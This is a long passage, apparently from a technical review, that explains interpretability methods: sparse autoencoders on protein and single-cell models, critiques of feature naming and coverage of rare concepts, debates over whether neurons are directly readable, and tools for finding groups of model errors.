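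Researchers also choose the dictionary size and $k$, and there is no theory for finding the right values. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of critical notes from Stanford on interpretability, calls training SAEs more art than science.

### Naming a feature

To name a feature, researchers run many inputs through the model, collect the ones on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. This is too slow to do by hand for a large dictionary, so researchers often use a language model. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features of ESM-2, a model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. For each feature, they gave Claude 40 proteins on which the feature was active to different degrees. They then checked the descriptions of 1,200 features by having Claude use them to predict how active each feature would be in a protein,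 and comparing the predictions with the measured values.

The check matters because a label can fit a feature's strongest examples and still be wrong about the feature as a whole. Simon and Zou describe three features all labeled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped part of certain proteins in bacterial membranes. Only one is specific to those receptors. The other two respond most strongly to them but also respond to other barrel-shaped proteins. Someone relying on the labels would wrongly conclude that the model has three features specific to this one family.

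A name can correctly describe when a unit is active but miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One of the model's neurons pushes the output toward the word "John" when a prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John. The neuron's inputs seem to mix two unrelated subjects, but its effect on the output is the same for both. Researchers also name SAE features from their inputs, so they can make the same mistake with those.

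### Matching features to a protein database

In a domain with good reference databases, researchers can compare features with established knowledge instead of relying on the features' names. Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark parts of proteins such as binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. They tested how well each feature's activity picks out the amino acids that belong to each of 433 Swiss-Prot concepts.

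Their score combines precision, the share of a feature's active positions that belong to the concept, with recall, the share of the concept that the feature finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Ordinary recall penalises features that are more specific than the database. For example, one feature is active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of several hundred amino acids in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.011, so its $F_1$ is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if a feature was active anywhere inside it. This feature was active in every domain in the test set, so its $F_1$ rose to 1.

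In the best layer, 2,548 SAE features scored above 0.5 for some concept, compared with at most 46 of the layer's 320 original activations. The gap is partly due to the SAE's size, since it had more than 10,000 features, and the shares were about 24% and 14%. The range of concepts is better evidence for the SAE, because its features covered 143 of the 433 concepts and the original activations covered only 15.

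About two-thirds of the concepts still have no matching feature, for reasons the next section covers. Swiss-Prot concepts also account for less than 20% of the features across layers. The rest could be noise, concepts outside the chosen 433, or biology that the database lacks. Simon and Zou identified one group of features without a Swiss-Prot label as responding to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules.

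They also used features to predict missing annotations. If a feature is active on a certain motif in almost every protein where Swiss-Prot marks it, and is equally active in a protein without the mark, the curators may have overlooked the motif. The model may instead have mistaken a similar stretch of sequence for the motif. Researchers can therefore use a feature to choose which proteins to check, but they need another database or a laboratory experiment to confirm the annotation.

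### An atlas of two cell models

Kendiukhov's atlas, from March 2026, covers a domain where the reference data are less complete. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene expression, meaning how strongly each gene is active, in about 30 million and 33 million human cells. Their input is a cell, and each position in the input is a gene. Kendiukhov ran 2,000 cells of K562, a line of leukaemia cells that laboratories grow, through Geneformer, and 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells through scGPT. A separate SAE for every layer then produced the atlas:

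| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Activations per position and layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features in each layer's dictionary | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features ever active, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average variance of the activations explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features matched to a database | 52.4% | 31.0% |

Kendiukhov infers that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions. This count depends more on the settings than on the model. It is the number of entries that were active at least once across 18 separate dictionaries, which was all but 419 of 82,944. The size of each dictionary was fixed in advance, and dictionaries twice as large could have given a total up to twice as high.

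Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes on which each feature was most active with gene sets from five databases, looking for overlap. The databases list biological processes, pathways (groups of genes that work together), interactions between proteins, and the genes that each regulator controls. Suppose 100 out of 5,000 genes belong to the cell cycle. Twenty random genes would include 0.4 of them on average, and the chance of getting eight or more is about two in a billion, so a feature with eight in its top 20 counts as a match for the cell cycle. Because each feature is tested against thousands of gene sets, Kendiukhov applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false matches at 5%.

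Many matches make biological sense. One feature in Geneformer's first layer is most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that drive cell division, and another on genes for copying and repairing DNA. But someone looking for gaps needs to know what share of the databases' contents the model covers, and the 52.4% figure measures only the share of features that match something in the databases.

Genes in the same pathway also tend to be active in the same cells, so grouping genes by raw expression would find some of the same sets without a model. Kendiukhov compared the SAE features with the 50 directions along which the activations vary most, and few coincided. Running the same matching test on raw expression, or on an untrained copy of Geneformer, would show how much the training added.

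About half of Geneformer's features match nothing. In the four layers examined, 95% to 98.5% of these unmatched features belong to groups of features that tend to be active together, and the groups also include matched features. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that most of the unmatched features are not random noise, but concedes that the result may be nearly unavoidable, since each layer has only 6 to 12 groups and they contain almost all its features.

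### Zeroing features one at a time

To find out whether Geneformer also uses its features, Kendiukhov picked 50 well-matched ones at layer 11, set each to zero in 200 cells, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and let the later layers finish. The test measured how much the model's outputs changed at the genes in the feature's matched category and at all other genes:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{average change at matched genes}|}{|\text{average change at other genes}|}$$

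A value of 1 means that zeroing the feature affected both groups equally. The median was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features exceeded 2, six exceeded 10, and one, which Kendiukhov links to the suppression of cell differentiation, reached 114.5.

The median is a better guide than the averages. Kendiukhov also notes that the mean change was 23 times as large at matched genes as elsewhere, but a single feature for cell division accounts for almost half of the mean change at matched genes. Some of the specificity also follows from the test's design, because zeroing a feature directly changes only the positions where it was active, and its category comes from the genes on which it was most active. The test is good evidence that these directions affect the outputs for those genes, but weaker evidence that the model uses a pathway as a unit.

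The same test on scGPT found nothing, with a median of 0.98 and none of the 50 features above 2. Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' real expression levels and gave every gene the value 1.0 instead, which probably weakened the effect. A fair test would need the real levels.

### The missing regulatory targets

The expression of two genes can rise and fall together because one gene controls the other, or because a third controls both. Biologists call this pattern co-expression and distinguish it from regulation, in which one gene controls another. Much regulation works through transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. A model that had learned regulation should predict which genes will respond if a transcription factor is lost.

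Kendiukhov tested this on Geneformer using cells in which experimenters had turned down a single gene. The test covered 100 genes, with 20 cells for each. Of these genes, 48 code for transcription factors whose targets appear in TRRUST, one of the five databases. For each gene, Kendiukhov looked for layer 11 features that were clearly more or less active than in undisturbed cells, then checked whether those features' top genes included more of the transcription factor's known targets than expected by chance.

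Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) produced a response specific to their targets, well below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. The atlas suggests that Geneformer represents changes in a cell's state but not the specific effects of losing a particular regulator.

One possible explanation was that the SAE had been trained only on leukaemia cells, which lack many transcription factors. Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells and repeated the test at four layers. Layer 11 was again the best, with 5 of 48 (10.4%). Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer's representations, not in the SAE or its training data.

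The conclusion is plausible because Geneformer learned from ordinary cells, where regulation and co-expression are hard to tell apart, and because Kendiukhov's earlier study of the attention components in both models also found co-expression but no additional regulatory signal. However, the experiment does not rule out the other explanations.

The new SAEs had the same design, dictionary size and limit of 32 active features as the original ones, and differed only in their training data. At layer 11, the original SAE left 18% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Regulatory information could lie in that remainder, or in directions that a larger dictionary would separate. Three transcription factors passed with the original layer-11 SAE and five passed with the new one, but none passed with both. If every test had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three of the 48 would pass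 by chance, so it is not clear that either SAE found any regulatory knowledge.

The perturbation test was also hard to pass. On average only 2.54 features responded to each gene, so a transcription factor's targets had to appear among about 50 top genes. TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and a target recorded in one kind of cell may not respond in leukaemia cells. The atlas has no positive control, such as the same test on the measured expression of the 20 cells, to show whether the test could be passed. If the known targets do not visibly change in that expression data, no reading of Geneformer's activations could have passed.

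To test whether the limitation lies in the SAE or the model, a researcher could train a probe on the same activations to recognise known regulator-target pairs, and compare it with a baseline that uses only gene correlations. If the probe outperformed the baseline, the SAE must have missed something the model represents. Otherwise, the result would support Kendiukhov's conclusion. Either result would apply only to Geneformer, because Kendiukhov did not run the perturbation test on scGPT.

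### Would another SAE give the same list?

The disagreement between Kendiukhov's two SAEs fits a more general finding. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a Llama model, only around 30% of the features recurred. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those trained with a penalty. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

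This weakens negative findings more than positive ones. A feature that reliably marks zinc-binding sites in new proteins is informative even if a second SAE splits it in two. The absence of a feature is much weaker evidence, because another training run might have produced one. To map the gaps in a model's knowledge, researchers would have to train several SAEs and check which concepts appear in all of them, even if the individual features differ.

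### Features in random networks

The dead salmon critique applies to SAEs too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores, which measure how well a description predicts a feature's activity, don't show whether the network was trained. The paper suggests this may be because the input data already has a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or because the random layers create such structure themselves. In either case, a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned.

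Simon and Zou's control experiment shows how a domain's databases help to evaluate SAE features. They trained an SAE on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled parameters, which produced hundreds of features for single types of amino acid but none for the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot. A feature that is active on every cysteine is easy to describe, but a random network can produce it because the input already contains the identity of each amino acid. Detecting a binding site takes information from elsewhere in the sequence. The objection is therefore serious for SAEs that researchers judge only by how easily their features can be described, but much less serious for the protein results.

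A related test leaves the network unchanged and randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values, in three ways, and trained only the rest. On activations from real language models, these SAEs matched fully trained ones on all the standard measures, so a high score on those measures doesn't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The same check would be useful for the cell atlas. If a partly random dictionary also matched half its features to the databases, the 52.4% match rate would be weak evidence that the learned dictionary had found meaningful features.

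### Comparisons with ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to a model's real concepts, they should make good detectors of those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) under conditions that should favour SAEs, such as few labelled examples, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. SAE features sometimes beat ordinary probes on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAE-based and ordinary probes as detectors of harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, where the SAE-based probes did clearly worse. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and other team members describe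 a broader shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on practical problems where they can measure progress.

Both comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named and labelled, which is the situation probes are made for. SAEs are meant for the earlier stage, when nobody knows what to look for, so the comparisons arguably test them on the wrong task. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on more open-ended work, including finding misleading correlations and faulty labels in datasets. The SAEs found some, though simpler methods found much the same.

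Someone studying a domain can use an SAE to find distinctions a model may represent, such as one between two kinds of kinase binding site, and then use a probe with proper labels and baselines to test whether the model represents them.

### Are the neurons already readable?

SAEs are meant to separate concepts that are mixed together in a model's neurons, a problem that may be smaller than most researchers believed. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers can study most neurons directly, without a second network. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped collect the early evidence for superposition.

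In this debate, "neuron" means a unit inside a layer's MLP, not an entry in the vector that the layer passes on. Simon and Zou's comparison of 46 with 2,548 used those vector entries, so it does not count against Cammarata.

Part of the essay revisits InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping the size and data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones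 drew coarser distinctions rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

If that holds in other domains, a cell model that is too small would have one neuron for several pathways that biologists distinguish, rather than representing some pathways in a form that is hard to separate. It would fail on cases where the distinction matters.

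For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate of how many neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, can be understood. Each neuron can be active in a positive or negative direction, and Cammarata counts these "poles" separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too precisely, because it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats that as natural growth, but a stricter judge might call it two jobs.

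The essay's critics mostly object that it concludes too much. The news report quotes three. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also objects that it stretches the word "readable". Cammarata has agreed that some readers took the claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

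In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a given passage or in random text. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Predicting how active the neuron is on each word is harder. Where neurons were strongly active, simulations based on the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching them off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have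 several unrelated roles.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models could do with a smaller share of their neurons: 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each piece of a word or sentence rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each of those neurons may have a clear description, and there would still be far too many for anyone to read through. In two other models built from experts, much of the apparent tidiness also came from the way the models sort text before it reaches the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate itself.

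Shone and Dunlap's results lie between the two positions. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But facts were spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing a large number of them, though these neurons generally stood for related concepts. In their follow-up on practical uses, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features have the same disadvantage when labels are available.

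If we read neurons directly, the list no longer depends on an SAE's settings or random starting values, but it still depends on the data. People name a neuron or an SAE feature based on the inputs they ran through the model. A feature that seems to detect only cell division in leukaemia cells may respond to something else in brain neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to both Goodfire texts, because one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate what models do in situations nobody has tried.

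## Why rare parts of a domain go missing

Simon and Zou's SAE had no matching feature for about two-thirds of the 433 protein concepts they tested. The protein model may never have learned those concepts, or it may represent them in a way that the SAE missed. The SAE's list of features would look the same in either case. Rare concepts are prone to both problems, because the model and the SAE each learn from data in which some concepts appear thousands of times as often as others.

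### Searching a dictionary for London boroughs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how completely an SAE covers a subject. They trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To find out whether a dictionary had a feature for a particular concept, they took three steps:

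1. They gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five features most active on the last token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. Claude wrote an explanation of what each of the five features responds to.
3. A person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept as the most important part of the feature.

A feature for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", barely counted as a Feynman feature, and one for such physicists in general did not. The search could miss a feature that ranked sixth or had too vague an explanation, so its counts are probably a little low.

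Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found. That is plausible, although a model could recite the list without a separate direction for each borough.

Larger dictionaries covered more. Some of the extra features were finer divisions of existing ones. For example, the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, which split into two in the next dictionary and eleven in the largest. Others were new, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

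### One over the number of live features

To see what determines whether a concept gets its own feature, the team searched for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four families: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts are rough, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb, but elements that occur often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that hardly occur did not. The frequency cutoff was similar in all four families, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

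The cutoff follows a simple rule. Let $N$ be the number of live features, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept has an even chance of its own feature when its frequency is slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N}$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features ($N$), so a concept has an even chance of having a feature if it is mentioned slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once per 5 million tokens is 2.4 times as frequent as $1/N$ and more likely than not has a feature. A concept that appears once per 100 million tokens is about an eighth as frequent as $1/N$ and probably has none. Giving it an even chance would take close to 100 million live features, or nearly 300 million in total if 65% were dead, as in the largest dictionary.

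Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is roughly $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE's $N$ live features represent the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. The count of live features is uncertain because it can miss features that rarely activate. A feature that responds only to something mentioned once per 100 million tokens has about a 10% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million, so it would usually be counted as dead.

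The team thinks it is quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. It estimates that a full search of every layer with the same methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

### Concepts that share broader features

A concept without its own feature can still be present in the SAE's reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state are together enough to specify New York City.

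Suppose each feature adds 1 to a score when it is active. New York City scores 2, Albany (the state capital) and Los Angeles each score 1, and Paris scores 0, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out New York City. A linear probe can learn this sum, and the model's later layers can use it too, even though the dictionary has no entry for the city.

Broader features don't always identify a single concept. If two neighbouring boroughs activate the same features equally strongly, they will be identical in the SAE's reconstruction, even if they differ in the original activations. A researcher can check for this by training one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstruction. If only the first probe can tell the boroughs apart, the SAE has lost information that the model has.

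### Why SAEs learn common concepts first

The borough study does not separate the effect of the SAEs' training data from the effect of Claude 3 Sonnet's. The two datasets were similar, so a word that was rare in one was also rare in the other.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs without a model, by training them on made-up activations. Each activation was the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. The most common directions were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Every direction was in the data, so every miss was a failure of the SAE. Rarity was not the only cause, because when all the directions were equally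 common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but the other three types still recovered almost none.

SAEs neglect rare concepts because training minimises the average error, and a direction that is rarely active contributes little to the average. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, work out the effect on learning speed. Suppose a feature is active on a share $\rho$ of inputs and its learned direction differs from the best one by $e$. For a feature that doesn't overlap with others, ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the direction on average by

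$$-\eta \, \rho \, e$$

An SAE therefore corrects its direction for a concept 20 times more slowly if the concept appears once per 100 million tokens than if it appears once per 5 million. Adam, the algorithm used to train many SAEs, narrows this gap by adapting its step sizes. But under the paper's simplifying assumptions, when concepts differ in frequency by a factor of 10,000, the speeds still differ by at least a factor of 100.

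Vafaii and colleagues designed an SAE whose learning rule compensates for $\rho$. On artificial data, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than standard SAEs did. They also measured how well single features detect concepts in 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The new SAE's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9% as its dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 features, while two standard designs gained about 0.6 points each. The tasks were not chosen for rarity, so this is only indirect evidence that the new rule finds rare concepts in a real model. The method also needs more computation for each input.

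Other researchers keep the usual SAE design and change the training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started from a small sample of physics text, retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a general web collection and trained an existing SAE further on them. Its features covered more of the rare words in physics papers than those of an SAE trained further on the whole collection. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs exclusively on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more variance than general SAEs of the same size. Some of that gain may come from the layout of exam questions, which is rare in general SAEs' training data, rather than from the medical content.

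The language model stays the same in these experiments, so if a concept gets a feature only after specialised SAE training, it was probably missing from the general SAE and not from the model. Kendiukhov applied the same logic to Geneformer by retraining on a mixture of cell types, but saw little improvement.

### How often a model has to see a fact

Frequency in the model's own training data matters as well, and researchers can study its effect without an SAE. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at relations that link a subject to an object, as "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let $s$ be the activations at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $o$ the final-layer activations from which the model predicts the object. Many layers lie between them, but for some relations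 a single linear formula comes close to the whole calculation:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ describes how a small change in $s$ changes $o$, and $b$ is a constant vector. The researchers averaged both over eight examples of a relation, rescaled $W$ by a constant and tried the formula on other subjects. Their main score, causality, measures how often they can use the formula to edit the subject's activations so that the model gives a different, chosen object, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

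They took 25 factual relations and dropped one from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For the rest, they counted how often each subject and its object occur together in the training text. The average count for a relation correlated with its causality score at 0.82. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). In each model, causality averaged more than 0.9 for relations above a certain count:

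| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early already had a good linear formula after 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens, so the number of co-occurrences mattered more than the stage of training. Some relations below the threshold also had a good formula. The larger models needed fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues point out that three models are too few to establish a trend.

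Unlike an SAE, the formula has no large training set of its own. It is built from the model and eight examples, so any link between how well it works and how often facts appear in billions of documents must come from the model's training. The model can still recall rare facts when the formula works poorly. After seeing five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars in the dataset, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The formula's causality score for that relation was only 44%, and the model could answer most of the questions in some way that the formula did not capture.

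The link can also be used in reverse, to estimate what was in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo-7B to estimate how often an object appears in the data. Its inputs were how well the linear formula works and the model's accuracy and confidence. When they applied it to GPT-J, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a regression on accuracy and confidence alone. Estimates of how often a subject and object appear together were barely better than always guessing the average.

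Single estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. At best, someone without access to a model's training data could average the method's estimates over many facts to judge roughly whether the data covered a subject.

### Results from newer models

The link with frequency looks weaker in a newer model. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and found a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.82 because they scored the formula by how often it gives the same answer as the model, counted co-occurrence within whole documents, and used rank correlations.

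A better predictor was how strongly the model associates the subject with the answer when the prompt names no relation. The team put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for" and used a linear readout of the model to see how highly it ranked the answer. This rank correlated with the formula's success at 0.74 in OLMo 3 7B and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked the facts that language models learn and forget during training, also concludes that frequency alone does not determine the outcome. When a fact first appears in training may matter too.

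Rohweder and colleagues also give a small but clear example of an instrument failing on facts the model gets right. They tested the linear formula on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo 3 names both cities correctly. The formula gave the right capital for only 12 of them: 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset, but 5 of the 13 that the team had added, which are rarer in text. Its wrong answers included Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco.

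With other rare names, the error may come from the model itself. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the readout ranked "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing" highest. The model apparently treats "Cnc", the abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, as computer numerical control, a way of running machine tools.

When a model can state a fact but a linear method can't read it, the method may not be the only cause. Mehri and Schütze (2026) give a reason to think so in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, such as "crab" for Europe. They then fine-tuned eleven models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on some of the subjects, so that each model learned to answer "crab" for Paris. Without ever stating the rule in training, they tested whether the model also answered "crab" for Munich.

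Success correlated at 0.87–0.92 with how well a linear probe had read the original relation before fine-tuning, but only at 0.63–0.74 with how well the model had recalled it. The correlation with probe performance was still 0.70–0.82 after controlling for recall, the numbers of answers and subjects, and how often the subjects occur in text. Poor readability is therefore partly a property of the model, which has more trouble building on knowledge that the probe reads poorly, even when it can recall that knowledge.

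### Telling a model's gap from an instrument's gap

Suppose an SAE has no feature for the London borough of Sutton. A researcher can start by asking the model which borough various streets are in, wording each question several ways. If the model does much better than guessing, it contains information about Sutton that the list of features leaves out. For a model that does not use language, the researcher can use cases where the right output depends on the concept, such as chess positions where only a pinned piece could stop a mate.

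The researcher next trains a probe on equal numbers of street names from Sutton and from other boroughs, using the activations at the last token of each name, and tests it on held-out streets. Sutton's rarity in ordinary text no longer matters much, because the researcher chooses the examples. The researcher also needs a baseline probe trained on the input's word vectors, since some streets may have "Sutton" in their names. The main probe should be trained on the original activations rather than the SAE's features, which may have lost information about the borough.

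Finally, the researcher can enlarge the dictionary. The $1/N$ rule roughly estimates the size needed, but training on text about London may take less compute. A larger dictionary does not always help. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes tests on GPT-2 in which the effect of dictionary size on how well a single feature detected a known concept varied by dataset.

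More features also mean more matches by chance. To correct for this, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. For one type of SAE, the corrected score peaked at 512 features and then fell. Rare concepts were a problem in this study too. None of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed such a bird.

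The results of the three tests suggest different explanations:

| Model answers correctly | Probe succeeds | Larger or specialised SAE has a feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The original SAE missed the concept |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model combines broader features, or the SAE is still too small |
| Yes | No | No | The model stores the knowledge in a form that linear methods miss |
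| No | Yes | Yes or no | The model represents the concept without using it in its answers, or the probe relies on the input |
| No | No | No | The model has a gap |

Three negative results are convincing only if the tests could have come out positive. The researcher should therefore repeat the tests on another borough that appears in text about as rarely as Sutton but that the model can answer questions about. If the probe and the larger SAE fail there too, their failure on Sutton is little evidence about the model.

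## Sorting a model's errors by concept

The three tests for Sutton work only if someone already suspects Sutton. A researcher who doesn't know what to test for can start from the model's mistakes and look for what they have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to look for chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, so they often made mistakes on patients without one. Missing an untreated collapsed lung could be fatal. But the dataset may not record who has a drain, so researchers can't directly calculate the accuracy for each group.

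### Planted failures in image classifiers

Domino searches for such groups in three steps. First, it turns each image into an embedding, a vector that stands for the whole input. For photographs it uses CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in the same space, so that a picture of a beaver lies close to the words "a photo of a beaver". Second, it divides the images into groups that make this quantity as large as possible:

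$$\sum_i \log \sum_j p_j \, P(z_i \mid j)\, P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label, $\hat{y}_i$ is the tested classifier's prediction, and $p_j$ is the share of images in group $j$. A group fits well if its images have similar embeddings, the same label and the same prediction. With $\gamma = 0$, Domino sorts images by appearance alone, and a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the kind of error. Third, Domino names each group by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the group's main class, and picking the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

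Nobody knows all the weak spots of a real classifier, so Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 cases with planted ones, built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, one subclass was rare in the training data, one subclass had many wrong labels, or the label was correlated with something irrelevant, as birds are with sky. Domino found the planted group in 36% of cases, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino ranked the right name for the group first among thousands of phrases in 35–41% of cases, depending on the kind of failure. It missed most of the planted failures, and the researchers warn that such a tool could give people a false sense of security.

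In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues look for a single direction per class. They train a linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings of held-out images from one class to predict which ones the tested model gets wrong. The resulting direction runs from images the model tends to get right to those it tends to get wrong. If the mistakes have nothing in common, the classifier does badly on new images, so its accuracy also measures how consistent the failure is.

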